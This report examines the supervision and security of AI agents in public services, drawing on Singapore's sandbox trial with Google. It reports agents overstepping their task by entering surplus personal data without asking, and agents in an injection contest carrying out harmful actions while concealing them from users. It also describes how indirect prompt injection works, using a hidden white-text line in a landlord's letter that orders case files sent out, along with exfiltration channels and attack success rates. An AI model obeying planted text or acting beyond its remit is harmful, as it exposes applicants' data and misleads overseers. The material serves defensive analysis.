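# Supervising and securing AI agents in public services: evidence from pilots and sandbox trials

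## What an AI agent does, how people supervise it and what its access exposes

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal, taking actions through tools in several steps and with limited human input. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most people first used language models as chatbots, which answer a question and wait for the next. Developers have since connected them to email, databases, web browsers and office software, so their output can change a record or send a message. Public authorities have begun to test and run such agents, for instance to check government websites for faults or to help people apply for social assistance.

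An agent in a benefits office could take over a lot of routine work. It could also use the access to records the office had given it to repeat one mistake across hundreds of files before anyone opened the first. Its safety depends on the people who supervise it, what it can access, and whether the office's systems are suited to use by software.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop: it reads the situation, chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it completes the task or needs a person. A tool is any outside function the model can use, such as a database search or a command that sends an email. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an expense claim. An employee asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount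 and the vendor, and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, that message becomes the input for the next round, and the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before it tries again. A chatbot could explain the policy, but the employee would still have to file the claim.

The model produces only text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into tool calls, returns the results and applies any permission rules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats the model, the harness, the environment and the institution that delegates authority as one configured system. A public authority that buys its model from a vendor can still influence the other parts, where most practical safeguards are.

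Average success rates can mislead when an agent works through a long queue. Zhu and Cai explain that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p* to the power *k*. An agent that handles 95 per cent of applications correctly therefore has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting through twenty without an error.

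Agents reach other systems in two main ways. One is a programming interface, or API, which is a defined way for one program to read from or write to another. Each call names an operation and supplies the values, such as a case number and a new payment date. The receiving system can check who is calling, refuse a malformed request and keep a record. A computer-use agent instead operates a browser or desktop as a person does, by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. *JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats to these agents, lists filling out forms and making reservations among their typical tasks.

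Computer use is attractive to government because it works with old software that has no programming interface. But the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen, so a pop-up, a changed window layout or a slow page can turn a correct click into a wrong one. Zhu and Cai recommend programming interfaces where these are adequate and computer use as a fallback, with the same rules for both. Without shared rules, an agent could click its way to a result that the programming interface had blocked.

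### Three modes of supervision

Pre-approval means that a person must agree before the agent carries out an action. In live monitoring, a person or program watches the agent while it works and can stop it. In after-the-fact review, a person checks completed actions and corrects any errors. The names for these methods vary, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the terms approval checkpoints, "on-the-loop" monitoring and batch review. An authority can combine these methods.

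Putting a person in one of these positions does not ensure effective supervision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the plainer terms of *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the person must be able to influence the system, know enough about its state and about what an intervention would do, act autonomously and stay attentive, and intend to do the job well. In an office, the person mainly needs authority, information and time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The modes of supervision also differ in how much they rely on actions being reversible.

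Pre-approval relies on this least, since nothing has happened yet. The person must see the proposed effect (the record, amount and recipient), have time to check it against something other than the agent's own description, and be free to refuse. The agent must also ask before it acts, because Zhu and Cai call a request made after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

The usual problem with pre-approval is the number of prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, has the same effect. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and to address this, its coding product lets them approve a whole plan at the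 start. This reduces the number of prompts, but it also means the person checks less of the detail. Someone who approves a sensible plan for paying arrears will not see the agent later enter the wrong account number.

Live monitoring removes the prompts but requires sustained attention. The supervisor needs a view of the work that a person can follow at the agent's speed, and a stop control that takes effect in time. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can manage this, because agents generate intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. A program can keep up, and *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes one, a rule engine outside the model that intercepts each action before it runs. In the paper's example, it blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Engineers can test and audit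 such rules, but the rules miss context, such as whether an email sent after the agent has read a document is the task itself or a leak.

People seem to shift towards live monitoring as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Many of them were presumably watching work they had requested and could judge. A clerk who supervises decisions about strangers may be less able to notice something unusual.

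With after-the-fact review, the agent finishes its task and staff check its work when it suits them. This requires complete records and reversible actions. *GoEX* (2024), an early proposal for this mode, combines it with an undo function and limits on the damage an action can do. Undoing an action is feasible in a database that the operator controls, but much less feasible in an email service. In public services, even a reversible action can cause harm before it is corrected. For example, a tenant whose payment is wrongly stopped may miss the rent before a clerk restores it.

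The choice of supervision mode should therefore depend on the stakes and how likely it is that the action can be reversed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) allows logging and later checks for low-risk navigation, and generally calls for a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, but adds that the agent should continue with any steps that do not depend on the pending decision. Otherwise, the queue of held cases gives managers a reason to reduce supervision.

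*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that supervision can cost enough to undermine the point of having an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so the finding is only suggestive. But these were expert users in well-resourced firms, and if they take shortcuts, caseworkers probably will too.

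### Why access creates exposure

In an invented case, a housing-benefit agent can open applicants' files, read the documents they upload and send email. An applicant uploads a landlord's letter as proof of rent. Someone has added a line at the foot of the letter, in white type on a white page, instructing the reader to send the last ten case files to an outside address. A clerk would see an ordinary letter, but the agent's software extracts all the text and places it in the model's input, next to the authority's own instructions.

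The model may then act on the hidden line. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an agent treats text in a web page, document or message as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. David C explains why this works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a short piece of text), and nothing in that process separates what the authority wrote from what the landlord wrote.

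Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed by using queries that keep data strictly separate from commands. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, or by marking which text is data, but neither method strictly separates data from instructions.

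The amount of harm depends on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns about the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The benefits agent has all three through the case files, the letter and the email account. Removing the email account would prevent the agent from sending out stolen files, provided that no other channel remains. Willison points out that there are many other channels, such as a request to load an image from a website or a link that a user clicks, both of which can carry stolen data in the address.

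A different hidden line might instruct a benefits office's agent to record the applicant's income as verified, an attack that involves no data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this by widening the last element, external communication, to include any change of state, meaning any alteration to a record or system. Under the rule, an agent should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check, if in a single session it handles untrusted input, has access to sensitive data or systems, and can change state or communicate externally.

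The hypothetical agent needs all of those powers to do its job, so under Meta's rule a clerk would have to approve what it sends and records. Meta admits that the design fails if the user approves actions without checking them, so approval fatigue is a problem here too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also notes that checking the outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or block other ways they might leak.

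An agent should therefore have only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The benefits agent would open one applicant's file instead of the whole register, draft letters without sending them, and lose its access when the case closed. Díaz and colleagues want an agent to hold each permission only while its current task requires it. David C cites a stricter rule, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading the landlord's letter, the agent could then do only what the landlord was allowed to do.

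Unlike filters that look for malicious text, these limits hold even when nobody detects the attack. Willison regards a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security, and an attacker can always reword the letter and try again. Least privilege also limits the damage from honest mistakes, though an agent with permission to change one file can still get that file wrong.

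### Infrastructure readiness

An authority can choose a sound mode of supervision but be unable to carry it out because its systems were designed for human users. Infrastructure readiness has four parts: interfaces, identity and permissions, logs, and staff and procedures.

The interface determines whether an agent can reliably reach a service. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of 166 countries, scored how well chatbots described public services and how well browser agents could reach them. Some agents read the page's code and others worked from screenshots. In every country, the chatbots scored higher than the agents. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the chatbots were asked about twenty services and the agents looked for one, normally a birth certificate. Some of the obstacles the agents met may also have been legitimate security controls.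 An authority's own agent also depends on the interface, since office software may offer a programming interface or only a screen.

Agent identity means credentials that show which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. If an agent uses a clerk's login, it gets all the clerk's access rights, and the records show its actions as the clerk's. Giving the agent its own credentials solves part of this problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers it probably infeasible to link individual mouse clicks to an agent, which is a difficulty for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish.

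Logs let people review an agent's actions afterwards. OpenAI says they should record at least the person who started the task, the agent, each action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. Because logs can contain personal data, OpenAI advises organisations to minimise or redact sensitive content.

What happens when something goes wrong depends on staff and procedures, and somebody must know who responds and how. OpenAI stresses that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations, because a credential the agent obtained earlier may still work after the task has ended, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises academic proposals that add incident reporting and rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. Gaube and colleagues insist that organisations explicitly assign and train overseers,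 since oversight does not arise by itself.

### What a sandbox trial, a pilot and a live service can show

A sandbox trial tests an agent in a controlled setting where its errors cannot affect real cases. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes one that Singapore's government ran with Google. Testers can plant a hostile letter, reset the system and run the same task fifty times, so sandbox trials are good at showing whether an agent can do a task and which attacks succeed. They are poor at showing consequences because, as Zhu and Cai note, replicas of websites leave out the people an action affects, along with account recovery and appeals.

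A pilot is a time-limited use of a system in real work, with real staff or members of the public. It can show whether clerks read the approval prompts on a busy afternoon and whether the agent copes with the documents people send. Its small size makes rare errors hard to measure. If 300 cases pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a service with 100,000 cases a year would have about 1,000 serious errors. Attackers also have little reason to study a small system that may close in three months, so a pilot may reveal little about attacks.

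Authorities can learn only from a live service how supervisors behave after a year of routine approvals, or what determined attackers try. Earlier tests cannot cover everything, because, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, developers build agents to find their own way through a task, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. However, failures in a live service harm real applicants, and the authority learns of them only if the logs or a complaint capture them. OpenAI advises organisations to set a checkpoint before they expand an agent's reach, where they document credible failures and abuses, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval.

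## Singapore's sandbox: three government tasks and the points where a person was needed

From August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies spent about four months testing computer-use agents on public-sector tasks. The agencies were the Cyber Security Agency, the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds the government's digital services, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which writes Singapore's guidance on AI agents. The four partners published a joint white paper in May 2026.

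In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo (2025), the minister for digital development, promised the agencies early access to a programming interface for Project Mariner, Google's agent for operating a web browser. She also raised the questions of what permissions agents should have, when humans should be in the loop, and who should be accountable if things go wrong. A later speech, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, compared the sandbox to trying one's own dog food and argued that a government that had not tried agents itself would have little credibility in governing them.

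The partners chose three tasks with different levels of risk: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. If the agent gets a website check wrong, an engineer loses some time. A mistake in a chatbot test could let an unsafe chatbot reach the public, and a mistake in an assistance application could cost a poor household money.

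The evidence on the agent's performance is mostly qualitative. Neither the summary by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore nor the most detailed press account of the white paper, Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*, includes a success rate, error rate or sample size for any of the three tasks.

### Checking government websites

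In the trial, the agent used a browser to check that a government website loaded, that its search box worked and that no unfinished page had gone public. It measured how quickly pages responded and whether a search returned results within a set time. It also had to tell finished pages from placeholders and from staging pages, which belong to the copy of a site where developers test changes before release.

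Testers planted three kinds of fault to see whether the agent would find them: inactive pages, filler text, and web addresses that wrongly pointed to the staging site. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore reports that the agent identified all three kinds.

Planting faults is a sound method because the testers know the right answers in advance. But they also need to count the healthy pages that the agent wrongly reported as broken, and neither account gives that number. An agent that flagged every page on a site would find every planted fault, but an engineer would then have to check every page. The tests also covered only the kinds of fault that the testers had thought of. A page can load quickly and contain no filler text but still give last year's income limit for a grant.

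The agency says that agents, unlike traditional scripted tests, interpret changing interfaces and use judgment. This is probably their advantage. An ordinary script can already measure response times and find dead links, cheaply and the same way each time. It has more trouble with faults that someone would notice only by reading the page, or with a site whose layout changes every few weeks. Neither account compares the agent with a script on the same pages, so the saving in engineers' time is plausible but unmeasured.

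Neither account mentions a point in this task where a person had to step in. The obvious point is at the end, when an engineer reads the list of faults and decides what to repair. An agent that only reads pages and reports on them can safely run without approval for each step, as long as the engineers don't treat a report that lists no faults as proof that the site has none.

### Testing chatbots, and the filters that stopped the tests

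Before an agency opens a chatbot to the public, testers send it difficult and harmful requests to see how it responds. This can take hundreds of prompts in several languages, and each chatbot has its own interface. A computer-use agent suits this work because it can use the same interface as the public, without a special connection to each chatbot.

Fintech News Singapore reports that the agent entered prompts with close to full accuracy across different languages and formats. The Cyber Security Agency makthe broader claim that the agent can perform large-scale safety testing reliably, though it adds that the implementation was "not entirely error free". Accurate entry makes a test valid, but a person or a system must then judge whether the chatbot's reply was acceptable, which is harder. Neither account gives a figure for how accurate those judgements were.

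Even rare entry errors could bias the results. If an agent entered 99 per cent of 2,000 prompts correctly, it would garble twenty. A chatbot that receives half of a dangerous question will often give a harmless reply, which the tester will record as a pass, so some of these errors would make the chatbot look safer than it is. A simple program could catch them by comparing the text in the chat window with the original list. People would then have more time to review the replies, especially the doubtful ones.

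The more instructive failure came early in the trial, when the model's default content filters interrupted the tests. These filters block prompts that they classify as unhelpful or potentially harmful. The agent's own model had to process a harmful request before the agent could type it into the chatbot, so the filter blocked the request before the chatbot received it. The filters worked as Google intended for ordinary use, where a blocked request usually matters little, but a safety test has to include such requests.

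Neither account explains how the partners got the tests running again. The Cyber Security Agency concludes that systems should be safe by default but allow some customisation within limits. This conclusion does not specify who should be able to change the safeguards.

The agent should not be able to switch off its own filters, because an attacker who can trick it into acting could also trick it into doing that. Individual testers probably shouldn't be able to either, since they may be in a hurry and have an obvious reason to remove whatever is blocking their work. Google has used a more formal procedure for a different product. Customers who wanted to remove some of the automatic filtering of responses had to complete its *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form*. They gave their application's purpose, the audience for its output and their cloud project number, and confirmed that they had authority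 to make the request. If Google approved, the change typically took effect in three to five business days.

A government testing team could work in much the same way. A named official responsible for the tests would request the change, and the supplier would grant it for one test project and a fixed period. The agency's public services would keep the default filters. A wait of a few days hardly matters for a planned test, but it would matter if the agency had to investigate a chatbot already giving people dangerous advice.

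Under this arrangement, a company that supplies both the testing agent and the model behind the chatbot can still influence how hard anyone tests its product. A government can deal with this by securing a contractual right to run adversarial tests before it buys. eGov AU's *Singapore's agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026), a commentary for Australian agencies, argues more broadly that contracts will determine how much control agencies keep over testing, monitoring, logs and changes to the model.

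Content filters are also separate from limits on what an agent can do, so the testing team can loosen the filter while tightening the agent's permissions. A testing agent may have to type a hateful sentence into one chat window, but it doesn't need to send email or open unrelated websites.

### One application for social assistance

Of the three tasks, the social assistance application depended most on people. Applying can be complex, and the information is often spread across several programmes. The agent guided applicants or social workers through the whole process and asked for clarification when information was missing or inconsistent. Neither account reports how many applications the agent completed, how many contained an error, or whether real applicants took part.

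The table follows a hypothetical application by a woman who has lost part of her income. The last column shows which details the partners reported and which are assumed for the example.

| Step | What the agent does | What the person does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Opens the application site | **Supplies** documents and signs in | Assumed |
| Household details | Copies names and the address into the form | Nothing yet | Assumed |
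| Income | Finds no payslip for March and asks for the figure | **Supplies** the figure | Reported: the agent asked when financial details were incomplete |
| Consistency | Finds four people on the form but three in the documents | **Supplies** the correct number | Reported: the agent asked about inconsistent information |
| Surplus data | Holds a medical letter that the form does not require | **Confirms** that it should stay out | Reported: the agent asked only occasionally, and often filled in surplus details |
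| Submission | Presents the completed form | **Decides** whether to submit it | Assumed: neither account states who submitted the forms |
| Award | Nothing | An officer **decides** the claim | Outside the task, which covered applying |

The woman gets the questions about income and household size only if the agent notices that the information is missing. According to Fintech News Singapore, human involvement would be important when, for example, the agent lacks the information to complete a field. But the agent could guess instead. If it copied February's income into the field for March, the form would look complete and the woman would not be asked.

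A misread figure would be just as hard to spot. The agents in the trial worked from screenshots. Many benefit forms are dense with information, and the Cyber Security Agency suggests combining screenshots with other techniques where accuracy matters, particularly for pages of this kind.

The person checking the form before submission therefore has to catch every error the agent missed. They should compare the form with the original documents, not with the agent's summary of them. It would also help if the form showed whether each answer was copied from a document, worked out by the agent or given by the applicant.

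It is less clear who should make this check. The applicant knows what she earned in March, but she may have asked for help because she found the form hard to understand. A social worker understands the form but may not know that the applicant's brother moved out last month. It would be best for them to go through the form together. However, the agency hopes that agents will reduce the need for in-person assistance, helplines and manual follow-ups. Those follow-ups deal with errors, omissions and incomplete submissions, so an authority that cuts them before measuring the agent's error rate will lose one way of detecting problems.

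The partners also discussed having several agents review and correct each other's work, an idea the agency calls exploratory. A second agent might well catch a mistyped figure, but it would have no information about the brother, and it might misread the same number if it worked from the same screenshots.

### When an agent may act before anyone checks

The partners advise basing approval requirements on risk. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, higher-risk actions may require pre-approval, while lower-risk actions can go ahead and be reviewed afterwards if the outcome is reversible and redress exists. Redress means that a person harmed by a mistake can complain and get it put right. It matters even when a mistake is easy to reverse, because someone whose appointment was cancelled may not be able to reach anybody with the authority to restore it.

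After-the-fact review therefore requires low risk, a reversible outcome and available redress. The agency's summary does not define higher risk or specify how to treat an action that is minor but permanent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's general guidance, gives high-stakes or irreversible actions as examples of steps that need human approval, so a minor but permanent action would need approval under that framework.

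The rule is easy to apply at the extremes. An agent can save a draft without asking, but it should ask before closing someone's benefit case. Submitting a form is harder to classify if the applicant can withdraw it only within, say, 14 days, after which it becomes permanent. Reviewing forms after submission would work if staff checked each one within a week and told the applicant immediately that it had been submitted. If they checked a month's forms together on the thirtieth day, the deadline would already have passed for about half of them.

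Withdrawal may not undo everything either. If payments run from the date of application, an applicant who withdraws a faulty form and submits a new one two weeks later could lose two weeks' money. If the scheme allows one application a year, withdrawal might use it up. The office will also have already received any personal data in the form. Pre-approval is the better choice here, and it takes little effort because each application is submitted only once. The 14-day withdrawal period can then serve as a second chance to catch an error.

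An email can be a harder case because it looks minor. Suppose the agent writes to the woman's employer to ask for the missing payslip and mentions that she is applying for assistance. The email changes no government record, but nobody can undo the disclosure. She should approve the email before the agent sends it or, better, ask for the payslip herself.

Even when an agent is only checking a live website, testing a feedback form by submitting it may send a real message to an office, where a clerk will spend time on it. On a test copy of the site, the same action is harmless, and the agent can repeat it as often as the engineers like. The risk of an action therefore depends on where the agent performs it, so an authority cannot use one list of risky actions for all systems.

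The rule covers only actions, but an agent can also do harm by failing to act. If the agent waits for approval over a weekend and the application deadline passes on Sunday, the applicant may lose her claim even though the agent followed the rule. Approval requests should therefore show any deadline and go to a second person if the first does not answer in time.

Computer-use agents make the rule harder to enforce. A programming interface can have a separate operation for submitting a form, which software can hold until a person approves it. A computer-use agent submits a form with the same kind of click it uses for "Next". IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and browser, and eGov AU lists this breadth among the practical issues from the sandbox.

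An authority can give the agent an account that can prepare a form but not submit it, or have the website require a separate confirmation from the applicant at the last step. Either is safer than telling the agent to ask before any important step and leaving it to judge which steps are important, because an agent that misreads a page may also misjudge what a click on it will do.

### How far the findings reach

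Google supplied the technology, helped write the findings and had commercial reasons to want a good result. The white paper appeared on the same day as a new National AI Partnership between Google and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) describes cooperation on health research, schools and business use of agents, and presents the sandbox as part of the effort to build trust in AI. Google's own announcement, *Accelerating AI impact in Singapore*, presents the sandbox in almost the same words. The government was hardly neutral either, since it wanted to use agents in its own services.

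This does not make the findings wrong. The partners reported several failures that reflect poorly on Google, including the blocked tests, hidden instructions that misled the agent, and applications with surplus personal data. These failures are more credible than the reported successes because neither Google nor the government had much to gain by inventing them. The successes would be more convincing if the partners had supported them with numbers.

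The scope of another Singapore project is clearer. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them. They specify 12 tasks and five types of risk, and each institute built its own system to test a common set of scenarios. The most useful additions to the sandbox results would be the number of runs for each task, the number of false alarms on websites, and the share of assistance forms with at least one error.

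The choice of tasks also limits the findings. Two of the three tested software, where an agent's mistake need not reach the public if engineers check the results. The third involved applying for assistance, but not deciding who should receive it. In the launch speech, Teo had also imagined an assistant for businesses that need licences from several agencies and have to book inspections. This was not among the three tasks, though it would have shown how an agent handles conflicting requirements and commitments to other people. The sandbox gives some support for using agents to check websites and prepare forms, but almost none for letting them make decisions about people.

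The technology dates from 2025. Neither the launch speech nor the agency's summary specifies which version of Google's model the partners used, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) gives an idea of how well such models performed while the trial was running. Google's new computer-use model completed 69.0 per cent of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark for agents that work on websites, as judged by a majority vote of three people. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and a repeat of the sandbox would probably produce fewer misread fields and wrong clicks.

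Most of the points where a person was needed would remain even with better models. The March payslip would still be missing, the applicant would still be responsible for what the form says, and somebody with authority would still have to approve a change to the content filters. More accurate agents could even increase automation bias at the final check.

Singapore has continued to test agents while preparing to use them widely. Fintech News Singapore reported the minister as saying that the errors and risks of agents that decide on people's behalf are "not completely well understood". On 7 October 2026, the government was still running trials and strengthening its frameworks for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later, the government launched a starter kit for organisations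 that want to test their own agents. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026).

The government has also begun to address Teo's question about accountability. *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (Thian, 2026) reported that GovTech was building a registry of who owns each agent and what it does, as Singapore prepared to give agents to around 150,000 public officers. If an agent makes a mistake, the registry should at least help an investigator identify its owner.

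## Singapore's sandbox: injected instructions, screenshots and surplus personal data

The sandbox partners also tested how the agent handled misleading text on a page and personal data it did not need. Fintech News Singapore gives the most detail on these tests, which produced the trial's weakest results. The published accounts again lack failure rates, but other groups have since measured how often injection attacks succeed, which gives a rough idea of scale.

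### Instructions planted in web pages

The partners ran injection tests in two of the three tasks, the website checks and the social assistance applications. They exposed the agent to pages where an attacker could plausibly have placed instructions, for example in an advertisement. Such instructions could trick the agent into treating a harmful action as a necessary step in its task.

This kind of deception suits web forms well. An agent filling in an application has to handle steps that nobody described in advance, such as a consent page or a second request to sign in, so a planted instruction that resembles one of these is harder to reject than one unrelated to the form. A human applicant also knows from experience that a box at the side of the page is probably an advert, whereas the model has to work this out from a screenshot that shows both the advert and the form.

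In the social assistance task, the agent occasionally went to other, potentially malicious websites after it misread text on the page as an instruction. Fintech News Singapore does not specify whether the testers had planted all of that text. If ordinary text can also mislead the agent, the problem can occur without an attacker. Government pages contain many sentences that could be misread this way. For example, a page about rent support may tell readers to check first whether they qualify for a different scheme.

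If an agent opens the wrong page, whoever owns that page controls what the agent reads next. The page could imitate the official form, and the agent might type a household's income and identity numbers into it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also warns of remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on the agent's machine. If several cases share that machine, one hostile page could expose the data in all of them.

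These tests suggest that the website checks are riskier than they first appear. The task involves only reading, but a browser can also download files and submit forms, and an injected instruction could make the agent do either. An authority that wants a read-only agent has to remove those abilities. It also can't assume that its own pages are free of outside text. Few government sites carry adverts, but many display comments or embedded material from elsewhere, and an agent that starts from a search engine will see adverts there.

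When the sandbox opened in August 2025, nobody had a reliable defence against injected instructions. That month, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

### What a screenshot captures

A computer-use agent works from screenshots. Before each step, the software around the model captures the screen and sends the image to the model, which finds the relevant box or button and returns a click or text to type. This works on almost any page a person can use, but each screenshot copies everything in view.

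If a benefits site displays the applicant's identity number at the top of every page, a forty-step application produces about forty screenshots, nearly all showing the number, although the agent needs it once at most. Fintech News Singapore lists identification numbers and financial details among the data that screenshots may capture by accident. On a caseworker's computer, a screenshot could also include a colleague's message or the next applicant's name. Telling the agent to ignore such details doesn't keep them private, because the model has already received the image.

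Unless the authority runs the model on its own machines, each image also goes to the supplier's servers. The agent's software may keep a copy as a record of the work, and the supplier may keep one for a time to investigate faults or misuse. In the launch speech, Teo linked the sandbox to better data protection and to Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers can run in their own data centres. Neither account of the results reports where the screenshots went or how long anyone kept them. An authority should settle both points before a pilot, because stored images from benefit applications would be valuable to thieves.

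Deleting the images immediately would make errors harder to investigate, because a reviewer who wants to know why the agent entered the wrong income needs to see what was on the screen at the time. One compromise is to keep the images until staff have checked the case, and only the list of actions after that.

Screenshots also make dense pages hard to read correctly. An image does not contain a list of fields, so the model has to infer from the layout which label belongs to which box. This is easy with three boxes but much harder with a table of twelve months of income for four people, especially if the software shrinks the image or part of the table is below the edge of the screen. If the model reads the wrong row, it produces a believable figure for the wrong month.

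An agent can also read the page's code, which usually names each field and contains its exact text. This should improve accuracy, but the code can include text that the page never displays, which gives attackers another place to hide instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the model Claude Fable 5.1, covers attacks on browser agents through either route.

### Data the form did not ask for

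The partners gave the agent information that the application did not require, to test whether it could tell what was relevant. In a significant number of cases, it entered some of the surplus information in the form, and it only occasionally asked a person to confirm first.

A hypothetical applicant uploads a folder that includes a hospital letter. The form asks only about income and rent, apart from a box for other circumstances, where the agent summarises the letter. Developers train agents to complete tasks, which probably makes them more likely to fill a box than leave it empty. The office now holds a diagnosis it never requested. If the applicant notices later, staff can delete the text, but the officer who decides the claim may already have read it.

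The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute argue that research on deliberate misuse misses risks of this kind, which arise in routine work. In their joint test, agents could complete a task and still mishandle data, according to a summary published alongside *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A pilot that counts only completed applications would therefore miss the problem, and might well count the form with the diagnosis in it as a success.

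Withholding all extra data from the agent can also make it less useful. Fintech News Singapore describes a trade-off between utility and privacy, because personal data gives the agent context for interpreting what it reads. The hospital letter might explain why there is no payslip for March, so an agent that had read it could ask the applicant a better question. But an agent that holds more data can also leak more, through its own mistake or an attacker's instruction. The agent also often has to open a document to tell whether it is relevant.

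Some designs ease this trade-off by separating what the agent may read from what it may write. The authority knows which fields its form contains, so ordinary software can hold a list of them and reject any value of the wrong kind. This works well for dates and amounts but badly for free text, so the authority might leave free-text boxes for the applicant to fill in.

The authority could also split the job between two models. One would read the documents and return only the facts on the list, and the other would fill in the form without seeing the hospital letter or any other document. This would also make injection harder, because text hidden in a document could reach the form only as a value for a known field. That value could still be false, such as an invented income.

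A simpler solution for identity numbers is to have software replace each number with a placeholder before the model sees it, and insert the real number when the agent types the placeholder. With screenshots, the software first has to find the number in the image and cover it. The method doesn't work for data the agent has to reason about, such as two incomes it must add together.

The simplest measure is to ask applicants only for the documents the form requires. Some people will find picking these out harder than uploading a whole folder, and sparing them that work is one reason to offer an agent. The Cyber Security Agency hopes for privacy-enhancing techniques that avoid having to choose between usefulness and protection, but its summary does not name any.

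### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people spent three weeks attacking 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a screen. The screen-based scenarios were close to what the Singapore partners tested. The organisers built simple booking systems, moderation dashboards and approval pages, and let participants place their attack text in spots such as sidebars and adverts.

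An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. Of the participants' 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent). In the computer-use scenarios alone, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2 per cent. This Google model dates from the same period as the sandbox, but the partners may not have used it.

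The definition of success lowers these figures in two ways. First, the organisers divided successes by all attempts, including the three-quarters that participants never submitted for judging. About 13 per cent of submitted attacks succeeded. Second, the figures exclude attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action but revealed it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, but almost half of those cases did not count as successes because of its reply. A public authority should care about the larger number, because disclosing that a file was sent does not undo the harm.

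The attackers, however, could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone who buys an advert and waits for a government's AI agent to read it knows far less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

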